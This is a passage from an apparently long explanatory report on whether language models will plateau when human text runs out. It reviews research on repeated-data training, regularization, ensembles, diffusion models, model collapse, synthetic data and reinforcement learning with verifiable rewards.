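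The size of the overfitting penalty depends heavily on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Raising it to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent. The table shows the perplexity that Lovelace and colleagues measured with 250 million tokens, with the model size and number of passes chosen using their law for each setting.

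| Training compute | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 23.1 | 20.3 |

The last column shows that the plateau in the middle column came from the training recipe. Without the last column, a reader could reasonably have concluded that a model could learn nothing more from 250 million tokens. However, strong weight decay raises the loss when a model trains on each text only once, which may be why developers with plenty of text had little reason to use it.

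### Regularization and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go if text were fixed and compute were unlimited. They mostly used 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard recipe, making more passes over the text eventually raised the loss. Making the model larger eventually raised it too, even with the best number of passes for each size, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

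They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, and a power law fitted to the four sizes approached a loss of 3.43 as model size grew without limit.

Kim and colleagues got below this limit with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, with different random starting values and the text in a different order for each, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the projection for a single model of unlimited size. According to a theory they cite, a pattern in data often has several features that are each enough to recognise it, and one model tends to learn only some of them, so an average over models can draw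 on all of them. This fits their finding that ensembles did best when each member trained for twice as many passes as a good single model, with half the weight decay, and so overfitted more.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong regularization, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
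| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the final one rests on curves fitted to the end points of other curves. The models that Kim and colleagues trained gave smaller gains. Their best single model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text, and their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. These gains are in addition to those from repeating the text, since the standard recipe already makes several passes over it.

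Repeating the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar results. The three recipes improved with more text at nearly the same rate, and their curves headed for similar floors, between 1.89 and 1.96. If that pattern continues, using a better recipe is like multiplying the text supply by a fixed factor, which delays the plateau but does not remove it. At the current rate of compute growth, a fivefold larger supply of text would postpone the data wall by about two years.

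Lower loss also brought better test scores. The best ensemble beat the best model without the stronger regularization by an average of 9 per cent on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions. Kim and colleagues also further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2 per cent of a single model trained on 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the model trained on more text kept the settings of an earlier project. A smaller batch size alone had raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

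An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model, which would be a serious drawback in a product. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble write text and trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that, for 100 million tokens, the law by Lovelace and colleagues predicts the lowest achievable loss at around 10¹⁸ FLOP and a higher loss with more compute. The loss rises because a developer has to spend the extra compute on a larger model or on more passes, and both increase the overfitting penalty. Developers can always use less compute than they have, so the predicted rise is a sign of a poor recipe rather than a limit in the text.

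Baron and colleagues blamed the fixed weight decay. They searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of text size, model size and number of passes, with models of 30 million to 398 million parameters. The best weight decay rose by about 58 per cent when the number of passes doubled and fell by about 45 per cent when the amount of text doubled. They also added a term for ensembles to the law. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe's best loss was 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much, which is a perplexity 14 per cent lower than the older recipe's best. Tuning without ensembles only delayed the point at which the loss began to rise, but adding ensembles kept the loss falling up to the largest budget they tried. The last tenfold increase in compute lowered it by only about 0.07.

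### Diffusion models

A standard language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model learns by filling in gaps, using the text on both sides. In the version described in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the training program picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each text and hides each token with that probability. There are about a million ways to mask a 20-token sentence, so the gaps differ on nearly every pass, whereas a standard model makes the same 20 predictions each time.

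Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 standard autoregressive models on 25 million to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes. The standard models did better at first, then overfitted. With 100 million tokens, they reached their best loss after about 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500 and eventually reached a lower loss. For the diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as new text for about 100 passes. Fitting the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for standard ones.

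On that formula, the ceiling on effective data rises from about 16 times the original text to about 500 times. The two figures are not directly comparable because diffusion models learn less from each token at the start. Earlier studies found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to match a standard model when each text appeared only once. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines that estimate. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arose because diffusion models need more training examples, which repeated passes can supply.

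A better measure of the advantage is how much text each kind of model needs to reach the same test score. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that a diffusion model with a billion parameters did about as well when trained on 500 million different tokens as a standard model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python for about 150 passes, and the diffusion model overtook the standard one on programming tests. Even the diffusion models overfitted when trained for enough passes on a small enough amount of text.

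The advantage of diffusion models may come mostly from hiding tokens during training, rather than from diffusion itself. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens, changing one part of the training setup at a time. An ordinary model averaged 46.8 per cent on six tests and a diffusion model 48.1. An ordinary model trained to predict the next token from partly hidden text scored 48.0, nearly all of the gain. Two older forms of regularization gave higher scores. Raising weight decay to 0.5 gave 50.0 per cent, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave 51.3.

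Ni and colleagues had also tried adding noise to standard models and reported that it narrowed the gap with diffusion models but didn't close it. The two studies used different models, text and settings, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which Kim and colleagues found far too low for this kind of training. Some of diffusion's apparent advantage therefore probably comes from comparing it with poorly regularized standard models.

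Both groups also found that a rising loss can be misleading. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the ordinary model's loss on new text began to rise after about 28 passes, but its test scores did not start to fall until about 84. Ni and colleagues attribute such differences to overconfidence. A model that assigns too much probability to wrong answers has a much higher loss, but it may still rank the right answer first on a multiple-choice test. A model may therefore keep becoming more useful after its loss stops improving.

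### How far this is from the frontier

The largest of these runs, which trained Ni and colleagues' Python models, each used roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, some 33,000 times less than Grok 4's training. The finding about four passes rests on runs of up to roughly 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The evidence for heavy regularization and ensembles comes from much smaller runs. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, less than a seventy-thousandth of the number used to train Llama 3. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their fitted exponents hold at frontier scale.

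The experiments also assume far more compute per token than any developer has. By a rule of thumb from Baron and colleagues, an ensemble of two models becomes worthwhile for 100 million tokens at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For 100 trillion different tokens, roughly the supply behind the 300-trillion estimate, the same rule gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 200 times the compute of the training run that would use up the text. An extrapolation to a million times more data is unreliable, but it suggests that frontier developers would use repetition and stronger regularization long before they turned to ensembles.

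The gains may also not carry over unchanged to frontier models. A model trained on 200 million tokens is still learning fairly common patterns of language, and the text contains many examples of each. A frontier model has already learned those patterns. The ones it has left to learn are rarer, and repeating the text adds no new examples of them. Repetition can help a model remember a fact that appears once, but a model may need many different examples of an unfamiliar kind of argument before it can use it. The experiments do not test this, since they mainly measure average loss and scores on easy questions.

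Still, these results make it unlikely that progress will stop suddenly when developers run out of new text. Researchers have reported several limits on training with a fixed set of text, and better training methods have raised each one. The remaining gains take a lot of compute, which is evidence of a slowdown but only weak evidence of a hard limit on what models can learn from the text.

### Model collapse

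Developers can also use spare compute to have models write new training text. The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose quality and variety over several generations.

Chance alone can remove rare facts when each model is trained on the previous model's text. Suppose a rare fact appears in one of 10,000 documents. A model learns the documents perfectly and writes 10,000 new ones, in which every fact has the same probability of appearing as before. The rare fact appears once on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it does not appear at all. If it does not, the next model can't learn it, and it is lost to every later generation. The chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten. Common facts survive, so the text becomes more typical with each generation.

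Real models make this worse because they don't learn the frequencies perfectly, and developers often use them to generate text at a low temperature. A low temperature removed blunders in the chess experiments, but in text meant for training it also removes correct material that is unusual.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a collection of the same size, trained the next model on that collection, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original articles in each generation's training data.

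Developers have no reason to throw away their original text, and in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of keeping it. They compared training each new model only on the previous model's output with training it on that output plus all earlier data. For a simple statistical model, they proved that error grows steadily when data is replaced but stays bounded when it accumulates. With accumulation, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the training set, so the extra error it contributes shrinks as 1/*n*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the error in their model never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level. In small language models trained on children's stories, loss also rose when data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

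Accumulation also gives each new model a larger training set and more compute. Kim and colleagues object that the comparisons by Gerstgrasser and colleagues hold neither compute nor data constant. The result shows that models can avoid collapse, but not that they make progress.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in the literature, some of them incompatible. Some researchers use the term when error grows without limit, and others when rare cases disappear, which can happen while average performance still looks good. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues define a model as collapsed if adding more data no longer improves it. They proved that, in a simplified setting, even a small fixed share of machine-written data can cause this.

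The last definition is closest to the glass ceiling hypothesis because it describes a plateau. But the proof assumes that machine-written data differs from real data in some lasting way and that nobody corrects the difference. It doesn't cover a developer who filters out the errors or gives real text more weight as the collection grows.

### Rephrased and generated text

Developers usually produce machine-written pretraining text by having a model rewrite existing pages once, for example by turning a rambling forum post into a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. Most of this text does not come from a long chain of models copying one another.

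In its *Kimi K2* report (2025), Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, compared rewording training text with repeating it. It trained an early version of the model on a collection of encyclopedia text and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored 23.8 per cent after ten passes over the original text and 28.9 per cent after one pass over ten different rewordings. The facts and the number of readings were the same, so the varied wording made the facts easier to learn or recall.

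In the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on natural web text, rephrased web text, machine-written textbooks and mixtures of these. Rephrased text alone was no better than natural text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster with large amounts of data. Textbooks alone led to clearly higher loss on many kinds of text, probably because they cover a narrower range of subjects and styles. Rewriting models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text than smaller ones.

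These gains are in training speed, and a mixture that reaches a given loss five times sooner may still level off at the same loss as natural text once the developer has used all the data. Rewording also seems to help models recall facts more than use them. In Abreu and colleagues' artificial world, it barely helped models combine two experts' knowledge.

Kim and colleagues came closest to isolating what a model can gain from its own output. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of real text, had it write new text without any prompt, and trained a second model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of the two. The second model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the real text alone. This matched the limit they had projected for a single model of unlimited size. They used no larger model, human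 instruction or outside check. They think the method works like a hidden ensemble, because the second model combines what the first learned with what it learns from its own random starting point.

### What machine-written text can add

This result seems at first to contradict the data processing inequality. Under this theorem, processing a record cannot add information about what it describes. For example, rewriting a weather log will not reveal the temperature on a day the observer missed. Likewise, a model's output can't contain more information about the world than its training data did.

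The theorem does not limit how much of that information a learner uses. Kim and colleagues' first model missed patterns in its 200 million tokens, and the second learned some of them. All the methods that work on a fixed text, from repetition to ensembles, narrow the gap between what the text contains and what a model has learned from it. Nobody knows how wide that gap is for a frontier model, so it is also unknown how much more these methods can improve one.

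When a stronger model writes text for a weaker one, the weaker model can also gain information missing from its original training data. A rewriting model trained on trillions of tokens may correct a mistake in a web page or add a missing definition. This helps a small company train a good small model, and it may account for part of the gains in published tests. It does not help the developer of the most capable model, because there is no better-informed model to write the text.

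Text can also record the results of calculation. A page that lists 89 and 97 as the prime factors of 8633 is useful to a learner that can't factor numbers, even though it strictly adds no information, since the number already determines its factors. The same is true of a proof that follows from familiar axioms, or a conclusion that follows from two papers nobody has read together. A model that spends a long time working out such consequences can write down things that appear nowhere in its training text, and later models can learn them directly. The supply of consequences is practically unlimited, so this kind of material need not run short when human text does.

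A model working alone also writes down false conclusions, and if it cannot tell them from the true ones, the next model learns both. A proof checker or software tests can separate them, which adds information that the model's own text lacks. No such check exists for a rewritten insurance manual, and rewriting cannot recover the office procedures that its author left out.

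## Experiments with learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a model learn from its own answers, as long as something can check them. It could refute the hypothesis's fourth claim, that no other source of learning gets past the plateau, because a system that generates its own experience does not depend on new human text. RL has produced large gains, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a language model new abilities or only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do after pretraining.

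### Eight attempts at one problem

One problem in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, concerns a town of 900 people. It gives the number who own each of four things, and the number who own exactly two or exactly three of them, and asks how many own all four. The answer is 73. A developer could train a model on such a problem as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions. They differ because it picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
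2. A program compares the final number in each solution with 73, and scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score. If two solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely.

The model then tries other problems and may return to this one later. Most experiments below use this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a close variant.

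Only the second step, the check, adds new information. The model wrote all the text, but the correct answer, 73, came from outside it. Each check adds very little, because it gives a single yes or no on a solution that can be thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. A solution with bad reasoning is also marked correct if it happens to end in the right number.

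A model learns nothing from a problem if all eight solutions fail or all eight succeed, because every score then equals the average. The same is true of the training tasks that developers buy. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts produces a mix of successes and failures in less than 1 per cent of groups of eight, while a model that solves it half the time does so in more than 99 per cent.

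People still supply many of the problems and answers, but RL needs far fewer problems than pretraining needs pages of text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) ran most of its experiments on about 53,000 mathematics problems, reusing them repeatedly. Computers can also make tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) generated programming puzzles from templates. For questions about databases, it had a language model write a query, ran the query to get the correct result, and then worked backwards to a plain-English question that the query answers. The answer comes from the database, so it is correct even if the model that wrote the query could not have predicted it. A model can therefore help produce a practically unlimited supply of tasks, but only where a computer can carry out the task and record the result.

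### Games without human examples

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned Go from a database of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules, began with random moves, and learned only by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaGo Zero improved by combining a neural network with search. The network picked out promising moves, and the search followed them several moves ahead, which usually turned up a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to pick the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner, which made the next search better.

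AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it became slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries of the Go board. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 games and drew the rest. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In these games, a lack of human examples did not set a ceiling.

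Trial and error worked in Go because of conditions that most work lacks. The rules are exact, so a computer can easily play millions of games and determine the winner of each. A program that plays a copy of itself also has an opponent that improves as fast as it does, so it wins about half the time and keeps getting useful results. Someone who handles a disputed insurance claim may not learn for months whether the decision was a good one, and cannot replay the case with a different letter to the customer.

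Language also offers far more possible moves than a board game. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, which already writes sensible attempts. But pretraining also limits what the model tries, and an attempt far outside its usual patterns will usually be nonsense and earn no reward.

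### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3, without first giving it worked solutions to learn from. It rewarded the resulting model, R1-Zero, for correct answers and for following a set format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a later analysis, describes how the model's answers grew longer and its scores rose during training. The model also began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". The RL stage took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute.

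R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It then used RL, trained the model further on examples of reasoning and other writing, and ran a second round of RL to make it more helpful and less harmful. Some prepared examples were therefore still useful, though the first batch was tiny compared with a pretraining set.

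DeepSeek-R1-Zero is less like AlphaGo Zero than its name suggests. AlphaGo Zero had seen no human games, while R1-Zero was built on DeepSeek-V3, which had already learned from a vast amount of human text. R1-Zero's habit of checking its own work may have come from that text, since Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found the same habit in base models before any RL.

### Does RL add abilities or select them?

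To find out, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one of them 10 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 6 per cent, and its pass@256 is over 99 per cent. After RL, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45 per cent, and its pass@256 has fallen to 50 per cent. Anyone who can make only one attempt at each problem would prefer the trained model, though it can solve fewer problems.

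Yue and colleagues found this pattern on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters during RL on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns are for 821 similar problems left out of the training.

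| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues also calculated that the trained model's solutions to two of these problems were among the texts the base model was most likely to write. They concluded that RL selects reasoning that the base model can already produce. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one raised the small model's pass@k at every k.

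Lucky guesses could account for some of the base model's successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning in five of the base model's six clear cases and in four of the trained model's six. The programming results are similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

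ProRL, another 2025 study, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the gains were uneven, with the range of solvable problems continuing to grow on some difficult tasks and levelling off on others.

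The clearest example of a new ability comes from Sun and colleagues. They adapted an old computer game, Manufactoria, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the program had to recognise tapes that contained a given sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after RL.

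Ordinary pass-or-fail RL had made no progress, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test, but it gave the model a starting point. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps the model passed less than 1 per cent of the time, so anyone who stopped the run after 400 steps would have reported a ceiling. Its score then suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

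Zero successes in 128 attempts does not prove that success was impossible. As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so a base model would eventually write every correct solution by chance. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new capability as a problem that the trained model can solve and the base model cannot, given unlimited attempts. A language model could hardly ever meet that definition if it were taken literally. In practice, researchers have to choose a number of attempts, and a small number makes an ability more likely to look new. *KARL* (2026), for example, reports that an agent trained to search for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, but the base model might have caught up if it had been given a few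 hundred.

### Why the studies disagree

A model can solve new problems without its average score rising. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that most RL updates cannot raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its success rate is probably near one in eight. At that rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem cannot make it any more solvable, but it does make the model's solutions more alike, and the model can then lose its rare successes on other problems.

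Chen and colleagues trained a model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. This was possible because a failed attempt in their set-up scores −1 instead of 0, so a model can learn to avoid what it tried even when all eight attempts fail. The table above also fits their account, since pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems between steps 150 and 450 but by only 3 on new ones.

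The difficulty of the problems matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on several kinds of task. On mathematics, its score with a single attempt (pass@1) usually rose while its score with 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) fell. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent.

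The researchers attribute both results to a change in which strategies the model chooses. They compared 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after RL, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used a single strategy in all 16 solutions. More problems become solvable when RL favours a strategy that the base model rarely tried, but the model loses a problem when RL suppresses the only strategy that works on it. About 13 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the base model's 16, though a larger sample might have included it.

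A rise in pass@k therefore does not prove that a model has learned a new strategy. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to one in 100, it is almost certain to solve the problem in the same number of attempts, even if it uses a strategy it already had.

Some of the disagreement may come from how models are trained before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level mathematics. When the model was first trained on worked solutions, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This earlier training cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found that it lowered pass@k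 at high k.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, came closest to reproducing both outcomes in one experiment. They trained small language models from scratch on text games in which a key usually opens a chest. The key fails by chance one time in five on an unchanged chest, but 5 per cent of chests have changed and open only with another tool, such as a hammer. After one failure, the chance that the chest has changed is 21 per cent, and after two it is 57 per cent, so the best plan is to try the key twice and then the hammer. Because the researchers wrote all the training games, they could control how often the games included a switch of tools at the right moment.

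When the switch appeared in one in 23 such decisions in the training games, 21 of 30 RL runs learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. With four or eight times as much RL, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 level, which suggests that pretraining had not set a fixed limit there.

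They could predict whether a run would learn the switch from the number of groups of attempts in which the switch would succeed at least once. A run had an even chance of learning it with about 35 such groups, and a 90 per cent chance with about 80. The figure of 35 applies only to these games and models, the largest of which had 85 million parameters. Still, the experiment shows how one team can find that RL only strengthens old habits while another, with more training or easier problems, finds that it teaches a new skill.

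For the glass ceiling hypothesis, whether RL can keep extending a model's abilities matters more than whether those abilities were in some sense already there. A model that writes a correct proof once in a million attempts is no use to a mathematician, but RL that raises the success rate to nine in ten has produced a useful ability. Once a rare solution becomes common, slightly harder problems may come within reach, as they did in Go. But if a proof needs twenty steps in a row and the model has a one in ten chance of getting each one right, it would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find the whole proof by luck. It would need partial credit or easier problems on the way, which someone or something has to supply.

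### How far more compute can go

To predict what more RL would achieve, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on new problems of the same kind, R₀ is the starting level, and C is the compute spent on RL. A is the upper limit the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a model reaches 50 per cent of the possible gain at C_mid, 80 per cent at twice that compute, 94 per cent at four times and 99 per cent at ten times.

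These experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters, and performance was measured on 1,000 problems kept out of training. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The best recipe had an upper limit of about 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02.

Several changes raised the limit. Calculating the network's last layer with more decimal places increased A from 0.52 to 0.61, so rounding errors had caused part of the apparent limit on learning. A also rose with a better formula for turning scores into parameter changes, larger batches of problems, and room for longer solutions. A larger model had a much higher limit and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

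Other changes mainly affected speed. A more efficient way of running the chips, which kept them from sitting idle, reached nearly the same limit sooner. How the program rescaled the scores also made little difference to the limit, A. But the improvements don't divide neatly into those that raise the limit and those that mainly affect speed. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their finished recipe, most versions reached a similar limit, and even the gain from extra decimal places almost disappeared for the smaller model. Apparently, several different improvements can fix the same weakness.

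This upper limit applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe, so it is not a hard ceiling on RL. The formula also assumes that a limit exists. R cannot exceed 100 per cent, so some levelling off is inevitable on any fixed test. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of compute brings the same gain. Up to 200 training steps, the two often fitted almost equally well, so early results could not show which one a model would follow. When they continued to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off in line with the S-curve.

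Gains from RL may also come to require an impractical amount of compute before they reach any limit. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord compared RL with inference, the compute a model uses while answering. In charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models, 100 times as much inference raised the score on AIME problems from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33 to 66. Ord estimated that going from 20 to 80 through RL would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. At that rate, ten times as much RL gives about the same gain as three times as much inference.

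RL was still good value at first, because a developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer, and because RL started as a small part of training. For R1-Zero, ten times as much RL would have raised the total cost of training by only about a third. The next tenfold increase would have more than tripled the total, and each one after that would have multiplied it almost tenfold. Ord thinks the cheap gains end at about this point. He estimates that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much RL, which no developer could afford.

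The comparison with inference is better supported than the millionfold figure, which depends on several rough conversions between kinds of compute. OpenAI's charts did not give the amounts of compute, and the main evidence comes from one mathematics contest. The estimate also assumes that methods stay the same, but Khatri and colleagues found that a better recipe can get more from the same compute. If Ord is right, RL faces a severe slowdown rather than a hard ceiling. He also credits RL with teaching models to make good use of much longer reasoning, which was about 30 times longer in one early case and accounted for most of the improvement.

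### Beyond tasks with a checker

General intelligence requires skill at many tasks that no program can grade. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would help with these tasks only if what a model learned carried over to them.

What a model learns by trial and error can carry over surprisingly well within one family of tasks. In successful runs of the games devised by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model almost always learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle at once. In one run, the model never tried the right tool on one obstacle during RL, but its probability of doing so at the right moment still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned the general rule of trying the other tool when the usual one keeps failing.

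Sun and colleagues tested how well such learning carries over to new problems, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had practised with rotating containers and rotating objects separately could often handle both together. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the ball repeat the same path for ever.

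Training a model in one subject has mixed effects on its performance in others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models from different companies, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests of other subjects, one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's training improved its programming, but not all of its other abilities. According to them, practice in mathematics helps with another task when both reward the same strategies, and does harm when it suppresses a strategy the other task needs.

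*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* summarises other research in which the reasoning that models learned through RL helped much less with general questions than with verifiable ones. It also reports that RL on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked solutions did. These results are evidence against automatic transfer from mathematics to everything else. But many of these experiments used small or medium-sized models and a narrow set of problems, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer trains a large model on thousands of kinds of task.

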